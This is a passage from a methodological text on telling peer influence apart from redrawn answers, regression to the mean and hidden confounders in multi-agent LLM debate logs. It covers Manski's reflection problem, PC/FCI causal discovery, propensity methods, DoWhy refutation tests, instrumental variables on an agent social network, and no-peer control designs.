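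Fresh draws should produce equal numbers of corrections and corruptions, apart from chance, even though the two rates differ. Debate logs can be checked for this pattern. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) recorded debates among three copies of one model on multiple-choice questions. With GLM-4.6, the initial majority was right on 152 of 200 questions. Debate overturned 6 of those correct majorities and corrected 5 of the 48 wrong ones. The correction rate (10.4%) is well above the corruption rate (3.9%), but the counts are nearly equal, as they would be with redraws alone.

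Across their full set of 6,925 debates, however, Li, Liu and Yuen calculated that keeping the initial majority every time would have prevented 251 corruptions but lost 804 corrections. Drawing new answers independently of the first ones cannot explain this imbalance. A second attempt that builds on the first could explain it, although private revision produced fewer right answers than debate in their follow-up with reasoning models.

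They also found that early disagreement can precede both corrections and corruptions. Redrawing the answers without peer influence would produce this pattern too. The chance that one of two draws is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p), which is 18% on the easy questions above and 42% on the hard ones. The questions on which the first answers disagree are therefore the ones where another attempt is most likely to change the result, in either direction.

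### Choosing questions by their first answers

Regression to the mean becomes more troublesome when researchers use the first answers to decide which questions to study. Suppose three copies answer the questions above, all of which are true-or-false, and then answer again from scratch without any contact:

| Questions kept | Right at first | Right on redraw | All agree at first | All agree on redraw |
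|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| At least one copy wrong | 35.7% | 43.1% | 27.7% | 44.8% |
| Copies disagree | 49.3% | 48.0% | 0% | 47.8% |

On questions that at least one copy got wrong, accuracy rises by more than 7 points. This is because the selection drops every question that all three copies got right, including many they got right by luck, but keeps those that a copy got wrong by bad luck. On questions where the copies disagreed, accuracy barely changes, but nearly half of the groups become unanimous. In a debate log, this pattern would look like agents giving in to one another without learning anything.

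Both kinds of selection occur in practice. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues kept questions that at least one agent had initially got wrong, and Hao and colleagues asked again only where agents disagreed. Comparisons between conditions remain fair if every condition uses the same selected questions, because all conditions then include the same regression to the mean. A comparison of answers before and after the exchange does not separate this regression from the effect of the exchange.

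Researchers can also select for unstable answers directly. Li, Liu and Yuen compared a model's sensitivity to arguments with its sensitivity to social pressure on the 200 questions where that model had changed its answer most often in an earlier test. They selected the questions without looking at debate outcomes, which prevents one bias. But a model is unusually likely to change its answers to such questions for any reason, including chance, so the rates of change may not hold for ordinary questions.

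### Shared weights and training data

A question's difficulty depends on the model answering it, so copies of one model have the same chance of getting a given question right, and they tend to make the same mistakes. In the cube problem, the copies first answered A, C and D. If, hypothetically, this model answers D 50% of the time, A 30% and C 20%, the copy that began with A has a 50% chance of switching to D on a fresh attempt, even without reading the other answers. In a debate, this switch would count as peer adoption, which means that the receiver changed to an answer a peer had given. If all three copies answered again independently, they would all choose D 12.5% of the time.

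Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so replacing the agents with better ones may make their remaining errors more alike. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered 6 of 46 difficult science questions incorrectly.

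Some measures exaggerate how similar models' answers are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and lists overlapping training data among the possible reasons. But it defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered every question with 50%, plus or minus a tiny independent variation, would have almost perfectly correlated errors because the outcomes are the same for both. The reported correlations therefore reflect shared outcomes as well as shared misjudgments.

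Agents can also agree for reasons unrelated to the content of a question. Some models prefer certain answer letters, which is why *The Cost of Consensus* shuffles the options for each question. Shuffling stops a preferred letter from always matching the same kind of answer, but copies of a model that see the same order can still agree because they prefer the same letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together. Ali found none in independent draws from one model, but they appeared when every question in a pass over the benchmark used the same random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. A shared seed can therefore make a whole run look unusually good or bad.

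### More attempts and different roles

Extra computation can make answers more uniform whether or not it makes them more accurate. Suppose two agents privately answer the same true-or-false questions, half of them easy and half hard. If each agent reports its majority answer from five attempts instead of answering once, its accuracy rises from 90% to 99.1% on the easy questions but falls from 30% to 16.3% on the hard ones, where most of its attempts are wrong. The agents then agree on 85.5% of questions instead of 70%, while their overall accuracy drops from 60% to 57.7%.

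More attempts would not solve this problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is less than 50% likely to be right. In the example, that is half of the questions. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common one to win, as *Debate or Vote* shows. If the hard questions had eight options and each wrong one attracted 10% of the answers, the right answer would get 30%, and a large enough vote would select it.

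In *Debate or Vote*, voting alone raised average accuracy more than debate did. Across seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.1%, a vote among five agents' first answers 76.9%, and the best of nine debate variants 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. A second attempt also uses extra computation. Zhao and colleagues gave single agents a second round in which they could read only their own earlier work, and these agents scored highest in 13 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

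Many systems also give agents roles, such as mathematician or critic. A role prompt can change an agent's accuracy before it reads any peer's output, although *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings on this as mixed. Roles can also improve a vote without making any agent more accurate. Three copies of an agent that is 60% accurate reach 59.4% by majority vote when they face the same easy and hard questions. If roles made their errors independent without changing each agent's accuracy, the vote would reach 64.8%. *The Cost of Consensus* notes that these effects are difficult to distinguish from those of communication in systems with roles, and therefore studies identical agents without roles.

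### The reflection problem

So far, the agents had no influence on one another. When they do, each agent is both a receiver and a peer, which makes causes harder to identify. If two agents' answers move together, either agent may have influenced the other, or the question may have influenced both. Economists face the same difficulty when they study classrooms and neighbourhoods, and Manski (1993) analysed it as the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Manski's later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), explains that the name refers to a mirror. Someone who sees a person and their reflection move almost simultaneously cannot tell from the movements alone which one causes the other to move.

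A linear version for groups of agents is

y = α + βȳ + γz̄ + ηz + u.

Here y is an agent's accuracy in the group, and ȳ is the group's average accuracy. z is the agent's own ability, such as its score when working alone, and z̄ is the group's average ability. u covers everything else. Manski calls β the endogenous effect, meaning that an agent does better because its peers are currently doing better. γ is the contextual effect, which is the influence of the peers' characteristics. For instance, able peers might write clearer explanations even when their answers are wrong. If something in u affects the whole group, such as a hard set of questions, it produces a correlated effect, which is not social.

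Suppose first that there are no correlated effects. Averaging the equation over the group gives ȳ = (α + (γ + η)z̄) / (1 − β), provided that β is not 1. Putting this back into the equation yields

y = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βη)/(1 − β)]z̄ + ηz + u.

We can recover η and the whole coefficient in square brackets from the data, but not β and γ separately. Suppose η is 1 and the coefficient is 0.5. Then β could be 0 and γ 0.5, or β could be 1/3 and γ 0, with many combinations in between. The group's average accuracy adds no information, because average ability already determines it.

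The difference matters to someone who wants to improve the system. Suppose a better instruction directly raises every agent's accuracy by 2 points. If β is 1/3, each agent also benefits from the others' improvement, and accuracy rises by 2/(1 − 1/3) = 3 points. If β is 0, the gain is 2 points. Correlated effects can also make z̄ predict accuracy when β and γ are both zero, as happens when a system sends its easiest questions to its ablest teams.

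Copies of one model answering the same question are an even harder case, because z is the same for every member and so equals z̄. The data then cannot separate an agent's own ability from any of the social effects. Manski's 1991 working paper of the same title proves that β is not identified when the variables that define the groups also fix the individual characteristics. It also shows that β = 1, with all other effects zero, fits any data of this kind. Each copy's expected accuracy equals the group average by definition, whether or not the copies communicate.

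*The perils of peer effects* (Angrist, 2014) makes a related criticism of regressions of individual outcomes on group averages. With no other variables in the regression, the coefficient is exactly 1 if the average includes the individual. If the average leaves the individual out, the coefficient depends only on the number of peers, m, and the correlation between outcomes within a group, ρ, and equals mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The agents in the two-difficulty example never communicate, yet with ρ = 0.375 the formula gives an apparent peer effect of 0.375 with one peer, 0.55 with two and 0.84 with nine. The apparent effect grows because the average of nine answers is a better indicator of a question's difficulty than a single answer, not because larger groups exert more pressure.

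Randomly assigning people to groups stops similar people from choosing one another, but group members still affect each other in both directions and may share later events. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (Zeng, 2026) separates β from γ by assuming that the unexplained parts of people's outcomes are independent. Its results for university study groups suggest that positive contextual effects on some personality traits were partly offset by negative endogenous ones, which a single combined estimate would hide. Copies of an AI model that answer the same question would violate the independence assumption unless the analysis fully accounted for the question's difficulty.

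### Similarity and influence in networks

If individuals choose their own contacts, those who communicate may resemble each other from the start. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey, they may be friends because both seek thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing under them. Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump if Ian copies him, but would make no difference under the other two explanations.

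Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to connect. When a hidden trait affects both how people behave and whom they befriend, one friend's trait is informative about the other's, even if traits are independent in the population. One friend's earlier behaviour then predicts the other's later behaviour through their traits, without any influence between them. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data cannot separate homophily from influence without strong assumptions or adequate measurements of the trait. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from environmental confounding, in which connected people share surroundings that affect them all. Agents in a debate share such an environment because they are all given the same question.

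Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people 5,000 times. Similar people were more likely to be friends, and each person's outcome depended only on their own trait and past. A regression nevertheless gave the friend's earlier outcome a negative coefficient in 4,010 of the simulations, when an unbiased method would have done so in about half. In about 77% of the simulations, when one person named another as a friend but not the reverse, the association was stronger in the direction of the naming. Researchers studying the apparent spread of obesity had treated this asymmetry as evidence of influence, but the simulations included no influence. Among agents, a hub that reads its workers' answers might show a similar asymmetry only because it runs on a different model.

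Conversely, influence can be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In a second simulation, people copied random neighbours, and their traits had no effect on their choices. Because neighbours tended to share a trait, the trait soon predicted the choices, and the direction of this association reversed during a single run. Similarly, if agents built on the same model mainly read one another, copying could make their shared answer look like a characteristic of that model.

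One remedy they describe uses a third person who is just as similar but could not have had any influence. With agents, a researcher can easily do this by generating another copy's answer to the same question and not showing it to the receiver. The receiver's revised answers will match the unread answers fairly often because the copies share the same question and weights. If the revised answers more often match the ones it did read, the excess is evidence of influence. This comparison concerns the content of the messages and does not show whether reading them is better than a second attempt alone.

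### When the researcher controls the prompts

Shalizi and Thomas point out that researchers usually cannot push Joey off the bridge to see whether Ian jumps, let alone repeat the trial. Researchers working with agents can run and repeat such experiments. They can decide who reads whom, which removes homophily in the choice of contacts, and they know the order of the messages. In a single exchange, the receiver's revised answer cannot have affected the first answers it read, so the two-way influence behind the reflection problem is absent. The problem returns in longer debates, where a peer's later message may already reflect what the receiver wrote earlier, and when researchers log only final answers or group averages.

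Shared difficulty and shared weights still confound the results when peers write their own messages. However carefully the researcher arranges the exchange, a correct message is more likely on an easy question, which the recipient is also more likely to answer correctly alone. As explained earlier, assigning messages by coin toss or using independently written ones breaks this link. A no-peer control on the same questions includes the same redrawn answers and regression to the mean, so both cancel out in the comparison. The researcher can also keep roles and the number of attempts equal, but reading a message still takes additional computation.

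In many working systems, agents decide when to ask for help, which reintroduces selection. Suppose an agent answers easy questions alone with 90% accuracy and consults a peer on hard ones, where the help raises its accuracy from 30% to 50%. The log would show lower accuracy with help (50%) than without it (90%), even though the help added 20 percentage points on the hard questions.

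## Causal estimates from logs: discovery, adjustment and instruments

Researchers often have only a log, because new runs cost too much or the models behind the old ones are no longer available. They can still estimate causal effects if they make assumptions about what the log leaves out. Causal discovery infers the causal graph from patterns of correlation. Adjustment compares cases that are alike in every recorded confounder, and instrumental variables use an outside source of variation that is close to random.

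### The claim that entropy drives correctness

Zhao and colleagues, whose entropy labels came up earlier, combine several of these methods under the heading "Entropy Causally Drives MAS Correctness", where MAS stands for multi-agent systems. They pooled 44,780 samples and selected 28 entropy measures that predict correctness without largely duplicating one another. Two causal-discovery algorithms, PC and FCI, searched these measures for direct causes of a right final answer. Three statistical methods then estimated the size of each effect:

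| Entropy measure | Regression | Propensity stratification | Propensity weighting | Direct cause in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, average per token | −0.771 | −0.123 | −0.146 | PC and FCI |
| First round, total | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.056 | PC and FCI |
| Final answer, highest token | −0.350 | −0.309 | −0.339 | PC and FCI |
| First round, largest spread within one agent's text | −0.278 | −0.152 | −0.127 | PC only |

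The regression figures are changes per unit of entropy. Propensity methods normally compare a treated group with an untreated one, so the estimate of −0.309 would mean that high entropy in the final answer lowers the chance of being right by about 31 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues do not state the threshold they used to separate high entropy from low.

Both algorithms list total first-round entropy as a direct cause, yet it has almost no estimated effect. The paper explains this by suggesting that it acts mainly through later entropy. But a direct cause has some effect that does not pass through other variables in the graph, so the explanation fits an indirect cause better. The sign of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives the weighting estimate as +0.056 in the table and −0.056 in the text discussing the table.

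### How PC and FCI find causes

PC takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works out which variables are correlated and which of these correlations vanish when other variables stay fixed. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain it with a graph of four variables. To put their example in terms of agents, suppose that prompt length and temperature vary independently, that both affect entropy, and that entropy affects correctness. The algorithm recovers this structure as follows:

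1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two that are independent, here prompt length and temperature.
3. Remove the line between any two that become independent when neighbouring variables stay fixed. Among samples with equal entropy, prompt length and temperature no longer predict correctness, so both lose their lines to it.
4. Look for chains of three variables whose ends have no line between them. If the ends were independent without fixing the middle variable, point both arrows at the middle. Prompt length and temperature therefore point to entropy.
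5. Direct the remaining lines so that no further pair of arrows meets in this way. Entropy must then point to correctness.

Zhao and colleagues also imposed an order of events. Measures of the single model come first, then those of the first round, then those of the second round and the whole sample, and finally correctness. No arrow may run backwards in this order, so none can start at correctness.

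If several conditions hold, PC finds the right graph in large samples, except that the data may leave the direction of some arrows open. Glymour and colleagues list independent samples, no hidden common causes and "faithfulness", which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly. The samples here are not independent, because the same questions recur across models and layouts, so the reported p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰, are too small. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* also warns that a single wrong independence test can affect the entire graph.

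Hidden common causes are the larger problem. Question difficulty is not among the 28 variables. Suppose it raises entropy and makes correct answers less likely, while entropy has no effect on correctness. If no recorded variable fully captures difficulty, entropy and correctness stay correlated whichever variables PC holds fixed, so PC keeps the line between them. Correctness comes last in the imposed order, so the line can only become an arrow from entropy to correctness.

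FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for hidden common causes and marks them with two-headed arrows. It needs additional tests because hidden variables can make it necessary to fix variables that are not neighbours of either variable being tested, as *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* explains. A third variable can help distinguish a hidden common cause from a direct effect. Suppose again that temperature affects entropy. If entropy affects correctness, temperature is correlated with correctness overall but not among samples with equal entropy. If hidden difficulty causes both entropy and correctness instead, temperature is correlated with correctness only among samples with equal entropy, because among those samples a lower temperature suggests a harder question.

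FCI's agreement with PC on three causes is therefore better evidence than PC alone, but it still depends on the tests being right when they find no correlation. Zhao and colleagues report elsewhere that moderate entropy helps on harder tasks while extreme entropy hurts. The test they used detects only linear relationships, so it can miss a pattern like this.

The algorithms disagreed on the fourth measure, the spread within an agent's text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a hidden confounder, "e.g., problem difficulty", may explain the disagreement. But if difficulty confounds one entropy measure, it probably confounds the others too, because they come from models working on the same questions. In the paper's results, the two leading entropy measures rise as benchmarks get harder, from GSM8K to AIME 2025.

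The overall agreement between the two graphs is also unclear. The appendix reports 58 connections for PC and 46 for FCI, but lists 80 as common to both, which is impossible.

### Propensity scores and the missing difficulty

After finding candidate causes, Zhao and colleagues estimated their effects by adjusting for 15 variables from the learned graph. Two of their methods use propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a case receives the treatment, given its recorded features. The following example has 1,000 questions, of which agents answer 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly, whatever the entropy:

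| Questions | High entropy | Of these, right | Low entropy | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (500) | 100 | 90 | 400 | 360 |
| Hard (500) | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

High-entropy answers are right 36 percentage points less often, although entropy has no effect. The propensity score for high entropy is 0.2 on easy questions and 0.8 on hard ones. Inverse probability weighting gives each case a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its entropy level, so rare combinations count for more. After weighting, the high-entropy group has 90/0.2 + 120/0.8 = 600 right answers out of 1,000, and the low-entropy group has 360/0.8 + 30/0.2 = 600, so the difference is zero. Propensity stratification reaches the same result by comparing high and low entropy only among cases with similar scores.

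Both methods work here because the data include each question's difficulty. Without it, every question would have a propensity score of 0.5, and the estimate would remain −0.36. In the real data, the single model's entropy partly reflects difficulty. Whether the single model answered the question correctly is a more direct indicator, and Zhao and colleagues found it to be by far the strongest predictor of the group's success, but it is not among the 28 variables in the causal analysis.

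The adjustment could also remove part of a real effect. In the imposed order, only one other variable is in the same early stage as the single model's average entropy. If the analysis of that measure used all 15 adjustment variables, it adjusted mostly for later variables, which may be consequences of that entropy.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis within 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and the leading cause lowered correctness in all but one. Differences between benchmarks or models cannot explain this result, but differences in difficulty between questions in the same benchmark still could. The causes also varied between settings. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search, PC and FCI agreed on only one direct cause, which was how often tool calls succeeded in the first round.

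### What refutation tests detect

The effect estimates come from DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference. Zhao and colleagues ran three of its checks, called refutation tests. One adds a random variable as a supposed common cause, which should leave the estimate unchanged. Another replaces the treatment with a random variable, which should bring the estimate to zero. DoWhy's *Refute the obtained estimate* gives both of these expected results. The third test repeats the analysis on a random 80% of the data, which should give a similar estimate.

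All the estimates passed, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that they are robust to unmeasured confounding, but these tests cannot show that. In the example above, the estimate without difficulty is −0.36, while the true effect is zero. This wrong estimate passes all three tests, because adding an unrelated random variable leaves it at −0.36, replacing the treatment with a random one gives about zero, and re-estimating on a random 80% of the questions gives about −0.36 again.

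The tests can expose coding errors, methods that find effects in pure noise and estimates that depend on a few unusual cases. They do not detect a hidden confounder, because a random variable is unrelated to entropy and correctness, whereas a confounder is related to both. The teaching guide *A Beginner's Guide to Causal Inference with DoWhy* stresses that passing the tests does not prove the assumptions behind an estimate.

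Passing the tests settles little, as an additional analysis with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, shows. In that analysis, total first-round entropy raised the chance of a right answer by about 17 percentage points, and the result passed every test. Yet Zhao and colleagues had concluded from the main analysis that higher entropy does not benefit correctness. They suggest that the larger model needs moderate entropy to start refining its answers.

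PyWhy's *Simulation-based sensitivity analysis* describes a separate DoWhy tool for hidden confounding, which simulates an unobserved common cause and shows how much the estimate changes. The analyst must choose the strength of the simulated confounder, either from knowledge of the subject or by assuming that it is no stronger than the recorded confounders. The tool produces a range of estimates under different assumptions, with no p-value.

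A simple version of this analysis assumes that entropy has no effect. The difference in accuracy between the high- and low-entropy groups then equals the accuracy gap between easy and hard questions times the gap between the groups' shares of hard questions. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For the real estimates, the 57-point gap in group accuracy between GSM8K and AIME 2025 can serve as the effect of difficulty. Difficulty alone would then account for the estimate of −0.123 for the single model's entropy if hard questions were 22 percentage points more common in the high-entropy group. Accounting for the estimate of −0.309 for the final answer would require a difference of 54 points.

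These imbalances would have to remain after adjustment for the other entropy measures. A remaining difference of 22 points seems possible, but 54 points would be very large, so difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation for the final-answer estimate. However, the entropy of a final answer and its chance of error can be two properties of one probability distribution, rather than cause and effect. For example, if a model gives the right option a 50% chance and spreads the rest over the others, its answer has high entropy and is wrong half the time.

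### The effect that passes through the second round

Zhao and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a remainder. In one calculation, differences between agents' average entropy in the first round had a total effect of −0.149 on correctness, of which −0.048, about a third, passed through the corresponding differences in the second round. The share was 29–33% across four versions with closely related measures. They conclude that early misalignment between agents compounds in the next round.

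The same numbers could arise without any exchange between agents. A hard question can make agents differ in confidence in both rounds and also make them fail, so first-round differences would predict second-round differences, and both would predict errors. Two other paths, which began with the spread within a single agent's text, had indirect effects opposite in sign to the total effect, so not every form of early dispersion fits the account.

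Even a correct estimate would not show whether reading peers helps. Every treatment in this analysis is a measure of entropy, and the single model's entropy is set before the group forms. None of the estimates compares an agent that read its peers' output with the same agent answering again without it.

### Would changing the temperature change only entropy?

Zhao and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section, where they write that their causal identification "relies on observational data and algorithmic discovery rather than controlled interventions". One of the two follow-up experiments they propose would change entropy by adjusting the temperature.

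Temperature would be a real intervention, but it cannot change entropy alone. Suppose a model must choose between two answers and gives the right one a probability p at temperature 1. At temperature T, the probability becomes

p(T) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

At T = 0.5, a correct answer's probability rises to 0.69 if it started at 0.6, but falls to 0.31 if it started at 0.4. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, so the effect of lower entropy on accuracy depends on which answer the model already favours. In a longer response, temperature also changes the wording, reasoning, length and variety of the messages that the model's peers read, and a change in accuracy could come from any of these.

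Zhao and colleagues have already run a small experiment of this kind as a robustness check. They tested Qwen3-4B at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on 100 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH500. Average entropy roughly doubled from the lowest temperature to the highest, for instance from 0.048 to 0.101 in the layout with a central coordinator. The groups' average accuracy was 73.7%, 74.0% and 73.5%, respectively. Temperature changed entropy but not accuracy, the pattern that hidden difficulty would produce in the FCI example.

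The experiment is too small to establish whether raising entropy lowers accuracy. The regression estimate for the single model's entropy, −0.771 per unit, implies that an increase of 0.05 would lower accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, and a test on 100 problems could easily miss a drop of that size. Temperature may also have had opposing effects that cancelled out. Still, the result does not support the claim that raising entropy lowers accuracy.

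### An instrument from two links away

An instrumental variable can deal with hidden confounders if it shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (Luo, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) sets out these conditions for pairs such as couples. The data can show whether the instrument shifts the treatment, and randomizing the instrument rules out shared causes. Whether the instrument affects the outcome in some other way remains a matter of judgement.

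Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, used an instrument without randomization. They studied Chirper.ai, a social network where language models run all the accounts, and kept 20,080 English-language agents over 52 weeks. GPT-4o-mini scored each agent's weekly posts from 0 for the most masculine-coded language to 100 for the most feminine-coded. The aim was to find out whether agents shift towards the style of the accounts they follow. The model is

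ΔX(i, t) = φX(i, t−1) + γP(i, t−1) + agent effect + week effect + error,

where X is an agent's score, ΔX its change since the previous week, P the average score of the accounts it follows, and γ the peer effect. The agent effect removes stable differences between agents, and the week effect removes changes common to everyone.

Agents and the accounts they follow may still influence each other or react to the same events. Fadaei and colleagues therefore used accounts two links away as instruments. If agent i follows j, and j follows k, but i does not follow k, then k's earlier score serves as an instrument for j's. They averaged over all such accounts. The estimate of γ is essentially the association between k's score and i's later change, divided by the association between k's score and j's score.

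This has a causal meaning only if accounts like k affect i "only through their influence on the behaviour of its direct followees". That is the exclusion assumption. The results, in standard deviations, were as follows (asterisks mark statistically significant estimates):

| Weeks | Ordinary regression | With the instrument | Instrument strength (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03* | −0.07 | 809 |
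| 9–16 | −0.02* | −0.79 | 6.8 |
| 17–24 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 48 |
| 25–32 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1,395 |
| 33–40 | 0.02* | 0.07* | 6,287 |
| 41–48 | 0.05* | 0.25* | 975 |
| 49–52 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 29 |

Fadaei and colleagues conclude that peers influenced agents in weeks 33–48. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument's F-statistic should be at least 10, so theirs was too weak in weeks 9–16 but easily strong enough in weeks 33–48. Its strength does not show that the exclusion assumption holds.

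Similarity between connected agents could break that assumption. The study found that, in every week, agents tended to follow accounts with similar scores. If i resembles j and j resembles k, then i probably resembles k, even if none of them influences another. The agent effect removes the stable part of this resemblance, but not the part that changes over time. Suppose all three post about extreme sports, and a big event gradually changes how such accounts write. Then k's score in one week predicts i's change in the next because both agents are reacting to the event.

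There are more direct routes too. The platform shows agents recent activity when they decide what to like or whom to follow, so i may read k's posts without following k. It also ran its agents on a pool of different models, and a change to one model could simultaneously alter how i and k write.

A small violation can change the ratio a lot. Suppose peers have no influence, but shared interests create an association of 0.02 between k's score and i's later change. If the association between k's and j's scores is 0.4, the estimated peer effect is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. If that association is 0.08 instead, the estimate is 0.25, the same as the published figure for weeks 41–48.

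In the two significant periods, the instrumental estimates were 3.5 and 5 times as large as those from ordinary regression. If homophily had inflated the ordinary estimates, a valid instrument would normally have given smaller ones. Noisy scores could have pushed the ordinary estimates down, or a violation of the exclusion assumption could have pushed the instrumental estimates up. Noise is likely, because the 287,849 weekly texts cover only about 28% of agent-week combinations. Fadaei and colleagues filled the gaps with an agent's previous score or, if there was none, its next one.

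### When repeated runs are enough

In some debate logs, chance supplies the variation that an instrument is supposed to provide. Suppose a log contains many runs of the same question, with the same model, prompts and settings, and all agents wrote their first answers independently. Difficulty and model are then constant, so a peer's first answer varies only because of luck in sampling. That luck is independent of the receiver's own luck. For a given question q, therefore,

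E[Y | peer wrote d, q] − E[Y | peer wrote a, q] = E[Y(d) − Y(a) | q].

The left side comes from the log. On the right, Y(d) is the receiver's outcome after reading a message drawn at random from those in which the peer answers d, and Y(a) is the corresponding outcome for answer a. The equation holds because sampling has in effect assigned the messages at random.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 two-agent runs of the cube problem, the peer first answers D, the correct answer, in 500 runs, A in 300 and C in 200. The receiver's final answer is correct in 400 of the runs where it read D (80%) and 135 of those where it read A (45%). The effect of drawing a D message instead of an A message is then 35 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.

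A log with many questions needs far fewer runs of each, as long as the analyst compares runs within each question before averaging across questions. Pooling all the runs first would make question difficulty a confounder again.

With three agents, comparing receivers within the same run would make right peers look harmful. If two of the three first answers are right, the agent that was wrong has two right peers, while each of the others has only one. The analyst can avoid this bias by comparing receivers that gave the same first answer in different runs. This also helps when a system starts an exchange only after disagreement, because that rule makes the peers' answers depend on the receiver's. The rule can also link the peers' answers to each other, so the analyst should then treat them together rather than separately.

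Other features of a log can also destroy the randomness. First answers are not independent if agents read one another's answers within the first round, as in the debate layout of Zhao and colleagues, or if they share a random seed. Changing the model version partway through the log can have a similar effect. Discarding runs with unreadable final answers is also risky, because the peer's message may have affected which runs remain.

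Even when the conditions hold, the comparison does not show whether reading peers is better than reading nothing. The 35-point difference could mean that a D message raises accuracy by 20 points and an A message lowers it by 15, or that D messages have no effect and A messages lower it by 35.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of an answer from the effect of its reasoning. Messages that end in D probably contain better algebra than those that end in A, and they may also differ in length or tone, so the 35 points are the effect of the whole message.

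The average covers only questions on which the peer's answer varies, because the others contribute nothing. Later rounds bring back the two-way influence described earlier. Comparing runs with identical transcripts up to the round in question would remove it, but free-text transcripts almost never match.

Repeated runs also offer a partial check on the entropy claim. The classifier of Zhao and colleagues chose among three runs of the same question, so difficulty was constant. Its gain over a random choice was 42% of the largest possible gain on GSM8K and 22% on MMLU. The recorded features therefore predict correctness even with difficulty fixed, though they include non-entropy features such as response length and time. This result does not show that entropy affects correctness, because runs with lower entropy also contain different reasoning.

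### Bounds

When the data and credible assumptions do not determine a single value, they may still limit the range of possible values. Manski, whose reflection problem appeared earlier, helped develop this approach, known as partial identification. The agent in the earlier example answers the easy half of the questions alone, with 90% accuracy, and consults a peer on the hard half, with 50% accuracy. The logs contain no easy questions answered with help and no hard ones answered alone, so accuracy on all questions could be anywhere from 25% to 75% with help and from 45% to 95% without it. The average effect of help is therefore between −70 and +30 percentage points. This range is wide, but it requires no assumption about why the agent asked for help.

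Assumptions narrow the range. For the receiver that was right on 60% of questions at first and 65% after reading its peers' messages, the interaction effect lies between −35 and +65 points without further assumptions. If a second attempt without peers would not lower average accuracy, E[Y(none)] is at least 0.60, and the effect is at most the observed gain of 5 points. If reading peers' messages does not lower average accuracy compared with such an attempt, the effect is also at least zero. Both assumptions could be false, since agents can abandon right answers with or without peers. Testing them requires second answers that the agents wrote without seeing their peers' messages.

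## Asking again without peers

Researchers can produce those missing second answers by asking each receiver the same question again without its peers' messages. This no-peer control shows how often receivers change their answers anyway and how accurate they become by doing so.

### From saved answers to paired comparisons

The design has four steps:

1. Let every agent answer alone, and save the first answers.
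2. Copy the receiver's state once for each condition, with the same question, options and earlier answer.
3. Ask each copy again in a separate call, with the same instruction and settings. Leave the peers' messages out of one copy's prompt.
4. Compare the copies receiver by receiver, and keep all answers to the same question together when calculating the uncertainty.

Studies copy the state in different ways. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of agents that estimate percentages, puts the receiver's first answer in the chat history as the model's own reply, so that the model treats it as its own position. Hao and colleagues instead quote the previous answer in the new prompt, without the reasoning behind it. Either method works if every condition uses the same one. If only the debaters saw their own earlier answers, the comparison would mix the effect of seeing those answers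 with the effect of peers.

Matching the instructions is harder. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) ends every version of its prompt with the same request to answer again as accurately as possible, and changes only the text before it. But the wording can't always be identical, because some debate prompts include an instruction to consider what team members said, which makes no sense when there are no messages.

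The fourth step matters because five agents' answers to one question are not independent evidence. A common solution is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole questions at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many questions as the original, and then recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### Five GPT-4o agents

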